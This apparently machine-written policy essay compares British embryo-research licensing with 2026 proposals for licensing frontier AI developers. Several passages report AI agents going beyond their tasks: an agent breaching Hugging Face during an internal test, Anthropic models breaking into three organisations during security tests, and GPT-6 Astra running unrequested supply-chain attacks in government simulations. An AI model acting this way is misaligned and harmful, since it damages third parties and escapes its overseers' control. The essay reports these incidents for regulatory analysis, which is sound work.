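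In free votes in the Commons, the share of voting members who took the permissive side was 65% on embryo research in 1990, 66% on animal-human embryos in 2008, and 75% on mitochondrial donation in 2015. These votes are only roughly comparable, because the questions were different and the last one concerned sick children. Supporters of licensing can read the rise as growing trust in the Authority, while opponents can read it as members getting used to each step before taking the next.

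### Does licensing wear limits away?

The Anscombe Bioethics Centre calls the way Parliament allowed an exception for mitochondrial disease a "playbook" for legalising more controversial things. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to make the exception. The centre says that members barely examined this clause, partly because animal-human embryos took up the debate and partly because any regulations would come back for a vote. When they did, in 2015, supporters presented the principle as already agreed, and neither Parliament debated it in full.

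That account is fair but incomplete. The method still has supporters, including Baroness Deech, the Authority's former chair, who suggested in the June 2026 debate that Parliament let ministers extend the 14-day limit by regulations. But the exception for serious mitochondrial disease has not widened in the eleven years since the vote.

Exceptions to a ban can also set precedents, as they did in France. Another revision of the French law is coming, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) examines what it might change for embryos, stem cells and embryo models. Germany moved its cutoff date for imported stem cell lines once and has not moved it again. The table therefore supports the claim that one permission makes another easier to ask for, but not that the second always follows.

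Critics have a stronger case when they say that the list of permitted research only grows. Parliament widened the research rules in 2001 and 2008, and it has never taken a purpose off the list. The 2008 change even allowed for true hybrids, which no scientist had asked to make. The centre quotes the former archbishop John Habgood, who came to see an "unending research programme, further and further removed from its original moral justification".

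British law has become more permissive about embryo research but stricter about which embryos can be placed in a womb. The same 2008 Act limited transfer to "permitted embryos" and banned parents from choosing a child's sex for social reasons.

Countries with bans have mostly loosened them too. Germany, France and the Netherlands have all relaxed their research rules, and none has tightened them since. The United States is the exception. Congress added a prohibition in 2015, and according to Kheriaty, the National Institutes of Health recently asked the public whether federal money should support any research that destroys embryos.

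The third criticism is that a regulator comes to share the interests of the people it regulates. The Anscombe centre supports this largely with statements by the Authority's own leaders. In October 2002 Suzi Leather, then its chair, told the US President's Council on Bioethics that the Authority had no members who opposed embryo research. She said opponents' views deserved respect but were "outwith the moral consensus in the UK at the moment", and that such members would obstruct decisions. Earlier that year Deech had told MPs that the Authority spared them direct involvement by ruling on "saviour siblings", children chosen as embryos to be tissue donors for a sick brother or sister.

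In 2005 a Commons committee criticised the Authority for campaigning to change the law and said it had "crossed the boundary from regulation to advocacy". The Anscombe centre makes the same criticism of the 2023 proposals, using speeches and board papers to show that the Authority was arguing for a new Act by 2021, before a minister agreed. However, the Act requires the Authority to advise ministers who ask, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023) says that ministers had asked. Both accounts could be true if the Authority lobbied ministers to request its advice.

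Winston's complaints are evidence against this charge. He thinks the inspectors harmed good research, and he told the Lords that specialists abroad laugh at the Authority. But his complaints don't clear the Authority, because a regulator can be hard on a particular laboratory and still want its field to expand. The 14-day limit is the only limit in the table that its enforcer has asked Parliament to relax.

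### Prohibitions inside a licensing Act

That request failed to move the limit because the Authority had no power to grant it itself. Every British limit that has held is an absolute prohibition. Where the Act left the choice to the Authority, it eventually approved cloning, mitochondrial research, animal-human embryos and genome editing. It attached conditions to its licences, some of them strict, but it did not hold out for long in any of those cases against a competent team with a serious purpose. Britain's record is therefore evidence for combining licensing with prohibition. It provides very little evidence about licensing alone, which none of the seven countries has tried.

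Defenders of the Authority can reply that the prohibitions and the licences depend on each other. On Franklin's account, scientists accept the prohibitions because the licences let them work, and the public accepts the licences because the prohibitions reassure it. On this view, without the licences, scientists would have spent 35 years fighting the whole Act.

Canada comes closest to testing whether prohibitions can last without a licensing body. Its prohibitions have remained in force for the 16 years since the Supreme Court ruled against most of the licensing provisions, which suggests that they can. However, nobody inspects Canadian laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed. Canadian scientists could also still use spare embryos, so the bargain that Franklin describes partly survived the loss of the licensing agency.

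So licensing may not be the reason the British prohibitions remain in law. It more plausibly makes people obey them, because laboratories must keep records and can lose their licences. The American scientists who stopped at day 13 had only guidelines and their reputations to worry about.

The combination also divides the work sensibly between the Authority and Parliament. The Authority can change its mind about a technique without moving the outer limit, and Parliament does not have to judge each experiment. Deech's proposal would make that division less clear by letting a minister initiate a change to the outer limit.

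### Attempts to abolish the Authority

The Authority has been harder to remove than some of the limits it enforces. In a draft bill of May 2007, ministers proposed merging it with the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the use of organs and tissue, to form a Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos. A joint parliamentary committee opposed the merger, and the government dropped it later that year.

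The next government tried again in July 2010, while cutting the number of public bodies. The Department of Health's *Triennial Review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2017) describes the plan to divide the Authority's work among the Care Quality Commission (which inspects hospitals), a health data centre and a new research regulator. A public consultation in 2012 drew 109 responses, and a large majority opposed the change. Ministers dropped the plan in January 2013. They instead asked Justin McCracken, the head of the Health Protection Agency, to look for savings in the two authorities.

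Later reviews reached the same verdict. The 2017 review found the Authority well run and declined to reopen the question of a merger. The 2023 review concluded that merging it with another regulator would save little and could reduce public confidence. In July 2026 ministers signed the Department of Health and Social Care's *Framework agreement between DHSC and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026), which runs to 2029. The government was abolishing other health bodies at the time. The impact assessments for its *Health Bill* cover closing Healthwatch England, which represents patients, and moving a safety investigator into the Care Quality Commission.

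This is a respectable record for a small public body, but the reviewers mainly examined whether the Authority was efficient and whether another body could do its job more cheaply, not whether it had restrained research. Many of the people they heard from also depend on the Authority. The 2023 review held no public consultation of its own, and its round table brought together patients, doctors, nurses and clinics. Licence holders may defend a regulator because it is competent or because it suits them, and we cannot tell which from the reviews.

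The limits could also have survived without the Authority. If the 2010 plan had gone through, the 14-day limit would have stayed in the 1990 Act, and hospital inspectors might have enforced it, though perhaps with less understanding of embryos. A regulator friendly to researchers, with the power to change the limit, would have endangered it more than transferring enforcement to another body.

### When limits have held

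The limits that lasted have several conditions in common. These conditions come from the same few cases they are meant to explain, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test on other technologies than as findings.

1. Changing the limit requires a new statute, and no timetable forces legislators to reconsider it. This describes the 14-day limit and the German ban. France reviews its law every few years, and President Bush's cut-off date lasted only until a president disagreed with it. The American budget clauses are an exception, but they sit inside large bills that few members would sink over one clause.

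2. An outsider can tell whether someone has crossed it. A count of days passes this test, and so does a ban on transfer to a womb. Whether an experiment is "necessary" is a matter of opinion, and that requirement has stopped very little.

3. No identifiable patient is waiting on the other side. Families with mitochondrial disease won an exception in Britain, and couples with inherited disorders won embryo testing in Germany and Italy. The surviving research bans mostly hold back knowledge whose future beneficiaries nobody can name. A working treatment that depended on a forbidden experiment would test them much harder.

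4. The people under the limit have something valuable to lose besides their liberty. In Britain that is a licence, and elsewhere it may be a grant, a university post or the chance to publish. Licensing contributes most here, because the Authority can take away a whole research programme without having to prove a crime.

5. They can get part of what they want in another way. German scientists have imported cells, American ones have private money, and everyone can read the results of research done abroad. This makes a limit easier to live with, but it also means that the world as a whole may be no more restrained than before.

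6. If the responsible body disappears, the activity stops. The lapse of the American ethics board in 1980 blocked federal grants for research on IVF embryos, whereas in Canada research on spare embryos carried on after the agency closed.

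## Proposals and laws for licensing frontier AI developers

As of early December 2026, no law in Britain, the European Union or the United States requires a frontier AI developer to get permission before starting work, as a British embryologist must before starting an experiment. Several laws require developers to publish safety plans, report accidents or admit auditors, and one lets officials order a model off the market. Some members of Congress want much stricter rules, and one proposal would require every AI company to obtain a federal charter.

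### What a licence could attach to

A frontier developer first trains a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Staff then test the model and often use it inside the company. The company releases it by letting customers use it on the company's servers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A government could require permission for any of these stages, for particular uses after release, or for the company as a whole.

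A licence for the company resembles a bank charter. The regulator examines the managers and their safety procedures, and can close the business by withdrawing the licence. A company that needs only this licence can still decide which models to build.

A licence for the training run would come earliest in a model's development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing one in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually have to wait for approval. The assessment could be a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear operators prepare. But the regulator can't test a model before it is trained, so it would mostly judge the developer's precautions and forecasts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025)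 describes chips that would not run a very large training job without a coded licence. The licence could be set to expire, so the authority could stop a developer by not renewing it.

A licence for release works like the approval of a medicine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this "approval regulation" and bases it on American aviation, drug and nuclear regulators. The regulator examines a finished product, but a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. A release licence would not have covered the breach, which began inside an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

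Governments could also license dangerous uses, such as searching computer networks for weaknesses. This would not affect most developers and customers, but it would do nothing about criminals who never apply or about a model that escapes its developer's control.

Any of these systems needs a rule about which models it covers. Regulators have mostly used the amount of computation in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds: the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. A company can work out the amount before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger because engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation.

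Registration, reporting and audit are all weaker than a licence. A registered company has told the government that it exists, a reporting company tells it what has happened, and an audited company lets an outsider check whether it follows the rules. In each case the company can carry on if the government does nothing, whereas a company that needs a licence must show that it meets the standard and wait for approval. Many recent American proposals fall in between. They would let officials block a model, but the company could go ahead unless they acted in time and could justify the decision.

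### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

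In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential early paper on the subject. They gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might fail: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the abilities spread quickly once others copy or steal the model. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one of the enforcement options they discussed.

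Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the idea into a legislative framework that September. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, provided they tested models before release, managed risks and reported incidents. Congress did not enact it. In September 2025 the same senators introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before releasing them, or pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill set no standard that a model had to meet in the tests.

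Biden's executive order had required large developers to report on their training runs. President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over frontier models than any other Western law gives a regulator. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computation threshold. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act does not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model.

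| Measure | What it asks of frontier developers | Permission in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | No, but the Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety plan, incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration from November 2026; safety plans and incident reports from January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | No |
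| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal and external auditors, voluntarily | No |

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, would have the state vet the people and organizations that check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state approve private bodies to certify models and would give developers who chose certification some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill would require developers to get the state's permission to train or release a model.

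Six technology leaders, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, signed the White House accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord did not rule out later regulation, but that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

Yet his administration had already stopped two frontier models through restrictions under export-control law, which led Anthropic to suspend access to them on 12 June. The restrictions ended on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Export controls are a licensing system, but Congress designed them to keep technology from foreign rivals, and they contain no test of whether a model is safe for the public.

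Britain has no frontier AI statute. In *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Smakman and Davies (2024) noted that the new Labour government had promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to introduce them. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

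China comes closer to requiring prior permission. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with the authorities, who in practice decide which ones may launch. The rules mostly govern chatbots' output and do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Bills in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto from Trump, who dislikes anything that might slow the AI industry. On 4 December AP found no consensus on what an AI law should contain.

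The purest licensing plan is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business, according to the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. A company could lose its charter for serious enough misconduct, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* compares to a corporate death penalty.

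The plan would require licences for both companies and releases. It also covers much besides safety, including union seats on company boards and a ban on owning both AI models and the data centres they run on. It is still a framework and does not define "AI company". If the term included every business that adapts a model for its customers, the new authority would have to decide thousands of applications, most of them for harmless uses.

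Most of the other proposals would let officials stop models instead of making developers wait for approval. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

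The bill has large gaps. It applies only to systems that cost over $100 million to train. If an operator sells access to a system, that system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. As described, the bill might miss a new model in its first months on sale. It also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the company does not offer to others. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but that breach involved an unreleased model in a test, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

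Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its sponsors. The bill relies mainly on disclosure. It would require published descriptions of each model, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The News reports that it would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Trahan is rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws and to require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

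In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been drafting a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block a model's release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September. An outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, followed on 19 November. This bill would add civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

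Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October comes closer to requiring prior permission. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, independent auditors would have to verify that a developer met federal standards before it released a covered model. If a failed audit prevented release, the auditor would in effect be granting the licence.

A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would impose an outright ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) rather than have a regulator license it.

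### What the developers want

OpenAI has changed its position twice. In May 2025, two years after asking for a licensing agency, Altman told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous". Reuters reported that on 9 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Such rules don't necessarily require companies to get permission, so this was not a return to the 2023 proposal.

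In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reasoning has some logic, since a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the public can place little trust in a voluntary pledge that the company can rewrite.

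In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. A month later, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would tightly limit when the government could intervene. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

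On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles. Frontier companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies could not use a model much more capable than its predecessors to develop the next ones for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. They also could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

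The last principle comes close to a licence for training. The essay's proposal would also let states go further than federal law, which the October draft would not. But it is only an outline, and an agency would set the thresholds. Amodei still rejects a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

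Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and stops new frontier models from working on their successors for 14 days. It calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) contrasts the delay with Google's release of four frontier models in about five weeks. If Anthropic's rivals keep going, the company has a commercial reason to want the same limits imposed on all of them. Congress therefore has a reason to get its technical advice from sources other than Anthropic, though the company's commercial interest is not a reason to reject the limits.

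### The case against licensing

The fullest academic criticism is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, in which Neel Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing might each fail to achieve their purpose or undermine another aim of public policy. Licensing is the hardest of these for the government, which has to judge in advance whether a company or model is safe enough.

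A common objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, responded to Amodei's essay by arguing that rules aimed only at laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had proposed no check on the officials who would control AI, according to Freedom Bunker. The right to appeal to a court partly answers the second complaint.

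Whether licensing would favour established companies depends partly on who needs a licence. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's framework covers only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. A start-up would have no duties under it until it reached that size. Jayapal's charter would also apply to small companies, which would find the cost hardest to bear. But even with a high threshold, established companies could shape the test that later entrants have to pass.

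Regulators also need people who can test a frontier model, and AI companies pay far more than governments do. Smakman and Davies, who studied British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, concluded that AI regulators would need independence, money and legal powers. They warned against letting companies design the measures used to judge their own safety. Most of the American bills would use outside evaluators to make up for the shortage of skilled staff. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay those evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who wants to be hired again may still be lenient, and the regulator would need its own expertise to notice.

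Open models are harder to fit into any of these systems. A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them, watch how people use them or shut down every copy. A licence that required any of these would rule out open frontier models. Supporters of strict rules may accept that, since a criminal can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Opponents answer that university researchers and small companies depend on open models, and that Americans could still download foreign ones. A national licence can do little about weights that someone abroad has already published.

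The hardest problem is the lack of an agreed safety test. Evaluators can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but if they fail to get that help, a more skilful user might still succeed. The model may also behave differently outside the test. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because their behaviour is getting harder to understand.

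Supporters of licensing can reply that medicines regulators also approve products without being certain they are safe, and then watch for side effects. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks the government to set binding standards now, arguing that companies cannot be trusted to write their own. A regulator could begin with what inspectors know how to check, such as who can copy the weights and whether staff can shut a system down. Such a licence would certify only the company's precautions, and the regulator would have to explain this clearly, because customers would probably take it as proof that the model was safe.

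## Which parts of the embryo regime would work for frontier AI

*AI needs you* (Harding, 2024), which has a chapter on IVF and the Warnock committee, contains the best-known argument that embryo law holds lessons for AI. Verity Harding advised Nick Clegg when he was Britain's deputy prime minister, and she later headed public policy at Google DeepMind. She groups IVF with the space race and the early internet as technologies that people steered through politics. She argues that the Warnock report drew clear moral lines and gave scientists practical rules, and that this clarity attracted investment rather than driving it away. She points to the some 400,000 IVF babies born in Britain since, and to the country's strong life sciences industry.

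Part of this is easy to accept, because companies can plan around rules they know. Roger Pedersen gave Britain's settled rules as one reason for moving to Cambridge in 2001. Devaney (2026), in *Regulate to Innovate*, also argues that how a government oversees a sector enormously influences its results. But the births are weak evidence, because IVF also became a large industry in the United States, which has no body like the Authority. Most British life sciences companies have nothing to do with embryos. The rules have also become less clear over time. An article on PoliticsHome points out that Parliament has updated the 1990 Act only once and warns that it may become "a barrier to innovation".

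Several reviewers preferred Harding's history to the lesson she draws from it. Aylett, in *How history suggests AI might be regulated*, found the book useful despite its "political blindness". A reviewer on Nordot complains that the history takes up most of the book, leaving less room for AI. Canon Mike Williams, in *Book Review*, published by Exeter Cathedral, doubts that we can learn much about a global industry from one country's example, and worries about how long Britain took to regulate IVF. Sue Halpern, in The New York Review of Books, thinks Harding "perhaps a bit too hopefully" suggests that governments can resist the pressure to develop AI without limits. Halpern is gloomier about the United States, where she sees company money and a hostile Republican Party as obstacles to any new agency.

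Peers made the comparison in the House of Lords in January 2026. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, asked for an inquiry into AI like Warnock's. She complained that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models, studies what models do, not what they should do (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). When she asked again on 26 January, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, praised the Institute but did not promise an inquiry (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). Three days later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had defended the cloning ban as a health minister in 2001, cited Warnock in calling for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones replied that a Lords committee had recommended Warnock's approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

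These speakers overstated Warnock's achievement. Baroness Harding said that the committee had settled public opinion, but the Commons backed Powell's ban seven months after the committee reported. Hunt said that Warnock had thought through the moral question before the technology was available. He was right about the 14-day limit, which nobody could reach for decades, but not about IVF, since the first IVF baby was almost four when ministers appointed the committee. Frontier AI is closer to IVF in 1982 than to embryo research past 14 days, because companies already sell the models and some of them have done damage.

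An inquiry could recommend principles for AI, but someone would still have to apply them. The peers said little about how the Authority works from day to day, so we have to infer from how its methods have worked with embryos whether they would suit AI.

### Counting, necessity and permission

Warnock thought the 14-day limit had succeeded because the days were easy to count and, as she said in an interview on BioEdge, "everybody can keep a record".

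Computation is the obvious thing to count for AI. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but does useful work 40% of the time. The run uses about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, three times the threshold in President Biden's order. An outsider could check the figure from the number of chips and the dates.

An embryo on day 14 has reached much the same stage in any laboratory, but the ability that a given amount of computation produces keeps rising. A limit on ability would follow the danger more closely, but nobody can count ability the way they can count computation. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle environments under the standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with software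 features designed by OpenAI. A regulator can use computation to decide which runs to examine, but computation would make a poor permanent limit.

A limit counted in days would work better in one respect, because it has the simplicity that Warnock valued. Under Amodei's proposal to keep a much more capable model away from work on its successors for 60 to 90 days, an inspector could check the log without having to agree with the company about how dangerous the model was.

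A necessity test would do little to restrain a whole training run. A scientist who chooses the right question can nearly always show that it needs human embryos, and a company that wants the world's most capable model can as easily show that it needs a very large run. The test would be more useful for specific risky steps. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A reviewer could have asked beforehand whether those tests needed any connection to outside systems and, if the company said no, an inspector could have checked that there was none.

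Few companies can afford a frontier training run, so a committee could consider each run separately. It would be harder to decide where a project ends. After the initial training, developers put a model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and software rewards success. This may continue for months, and dangerous behaviour can appear at any point. A British research team has to stop growing an embryo within 14 days, but AI developers go on to train a model further, use it internally and build it into products. The licence would have to cover all of these stages.

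An American regulator would also find it harder to read its statute broadly, as the Authority did with cloning. Halpern points out that in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, which had given federal agencies leeway to interpret the laws they administer. Congress would therefore have to describe in advance what needed a licence.

### Who decides and who is responsible

Lay members could judge at least as well as engineers how much risk the public should bear for a company's product. They might also reassure people. Halpern cites a poll in which 83% of respondents did not trust AI companies to develop their systems responsibly.

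Lay members of an AI regulator would be less able to judge how large a risk was, because AI engineers often cannot predict what a model will do as well as embryologists can usually predict what will happen in the dish. In a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief, Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that, by the admission of Anthropic's chief executive, we understand only 3% of how current systems work. A lay majority would therefore depend heavily on the regulator's technical staff. Britain already has some technical staff in the AI Security Institute, which the minister said had tested more than 30 models. Lord Tarassenko noted that this testing relies on voluntary agreements, and wanted the government to consider compelling companies to give the Institute access to their models. The regulator would also need to apply the Authority's rule on conflicts of interest carefully, because many of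 the best-informed people probably own shares in the companies.

The requirement to name one responsible person would transfer with little change. A developer could name the head of a training run, and the regulator could require that person to have the power to stop it. Halpern prefers a wider scheme from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, under which AI engineers would need professional licences, as doctors do, and follow codes of conduct. Sharma's plan could make more engineers willing to refuse dangerous work, but it lacks the practical merit of the British rule, which would give the regulator a named person to call when a run went wrong.

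The named person's job would be harder than an embryologist's, though. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Holding someone responsible for work that a model leads would be fair only if they could see what the model was doing and had time to check it.

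### Inspection, penalties and prohibitions

The 1990 Act requires the Authority to inspect clinics at least every two years. HFEA (2022) called this rigid and preferred to base inspections on risk, with fewer for clinics that perform well. Two years would be far too long for frontier developers. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber risk in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, and named its first "Critical" model on 1 September. An inspector would need to be on site most of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, so neither can easily call an on-site inspector impractical.

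An AI regulator could also check a developer's account of its runs against the records of its chip or data centre suppliers, much as the Authority can check a laboratory's records against a clinic's.

Criminal penalties suit deliberate acts, so Parliament could make it a crime to start a large run without a licence, lie in an application or defy an order to stop. They are less suited to accidents, such as a model doing something that nobody ordered or foresaw. The 1990 Act excuses people who took all reasonable steps, but engineers have not agreed what those steps are when hundreds of agents work at once. Punishing every escape would also give companies a reason not to look for escapes. Anthropic disclosed the three breaches itself, and a sensible law would preserve the incentive to do so.

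The absolute prohibitions are the part of British embryo law that has held best, but they would be the hardest to copy, because superintelligence is harder to recognise than the physical act of placing an embryo in a woman. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that general AI was still at the first of five levels on a scale with superintelligence at the top, though he mentioned other experts who think it is much further advanced. He considered a moratorium unenforceable.

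A legislature could instead prohibit narrower acts, such as running a frontier model that its developer cannot shut down, or publishing the weights of a model that official testers have found capable of serious cyberattacks. The first prohibition would be easier to enforce, because the second depends on a test whose result may be disputed. Even narrow prohibitions go out of date. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warned in June 2026 that stem-cell-based embryo models had outpaced the 1990 Act, leaving scientists at risk of legal action that could halt the field. The Act took about three decades to fall behind, but an AI statute could do so in two or three years.

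### An imagined training run

Suppose that in early 2026 a developer had asked an AI authority for permission for the run described earlier, with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations followed by several months of reinforcement learning. Suppose also that the authority followed the same steps as the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority.

| Step | What the committee asks | Could anyone have answered in 2026? |
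|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the run exceed the computation threshold? | Yes, from the chips and the dates |
| Responsible person | Who supervises the run and can stop it? | Yes |
| Purpose | Does it serve an aim listed in the law? | Yes, though almost any run would pass |
| Necessity | Would a smaller or existing model do? | Only if the purpose is narrow |
| Peer review | What will the model be able to do? | Roughly for general ability, poorly for particular dangers |
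| Inspection | Can staff protect the weights, contain the agents and shut everything down? | Partly, since a test can find faults but cannot prove there are none |
| Decision | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No, because there was no agreed standard |

Peer reviewers could have guessed the model's general capability fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group, found in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Specific dangers do not follow such a trend. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of simulations, the model completed an unrequested attack through the target's software suppliers, on systems outside its task, compared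 with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A reviewer who had only the plans for the run could not have predicted this result.

Under the 1990 Act, the committee may grant a licence only if it is satisfied that each requirement is met. If it applied a requirement of acceptable risk strictly, it would have to refuse this run and probably every other run of the same size. Applying it loosely would mean accepting the developer's own forecast.

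An AI committee could avoid that choice by licensing the run in stages, much as Kathy Niakan divided her genome-editing project. It could permit the initial training, have testers examine the saved model, and decide again before reinforcement learning, before staff used the model in their own work, and before release. By the later stages it would be judging a model that already existed. It would still need to say what result was bad enough to stop the work, preferably before the developer had spent the money.

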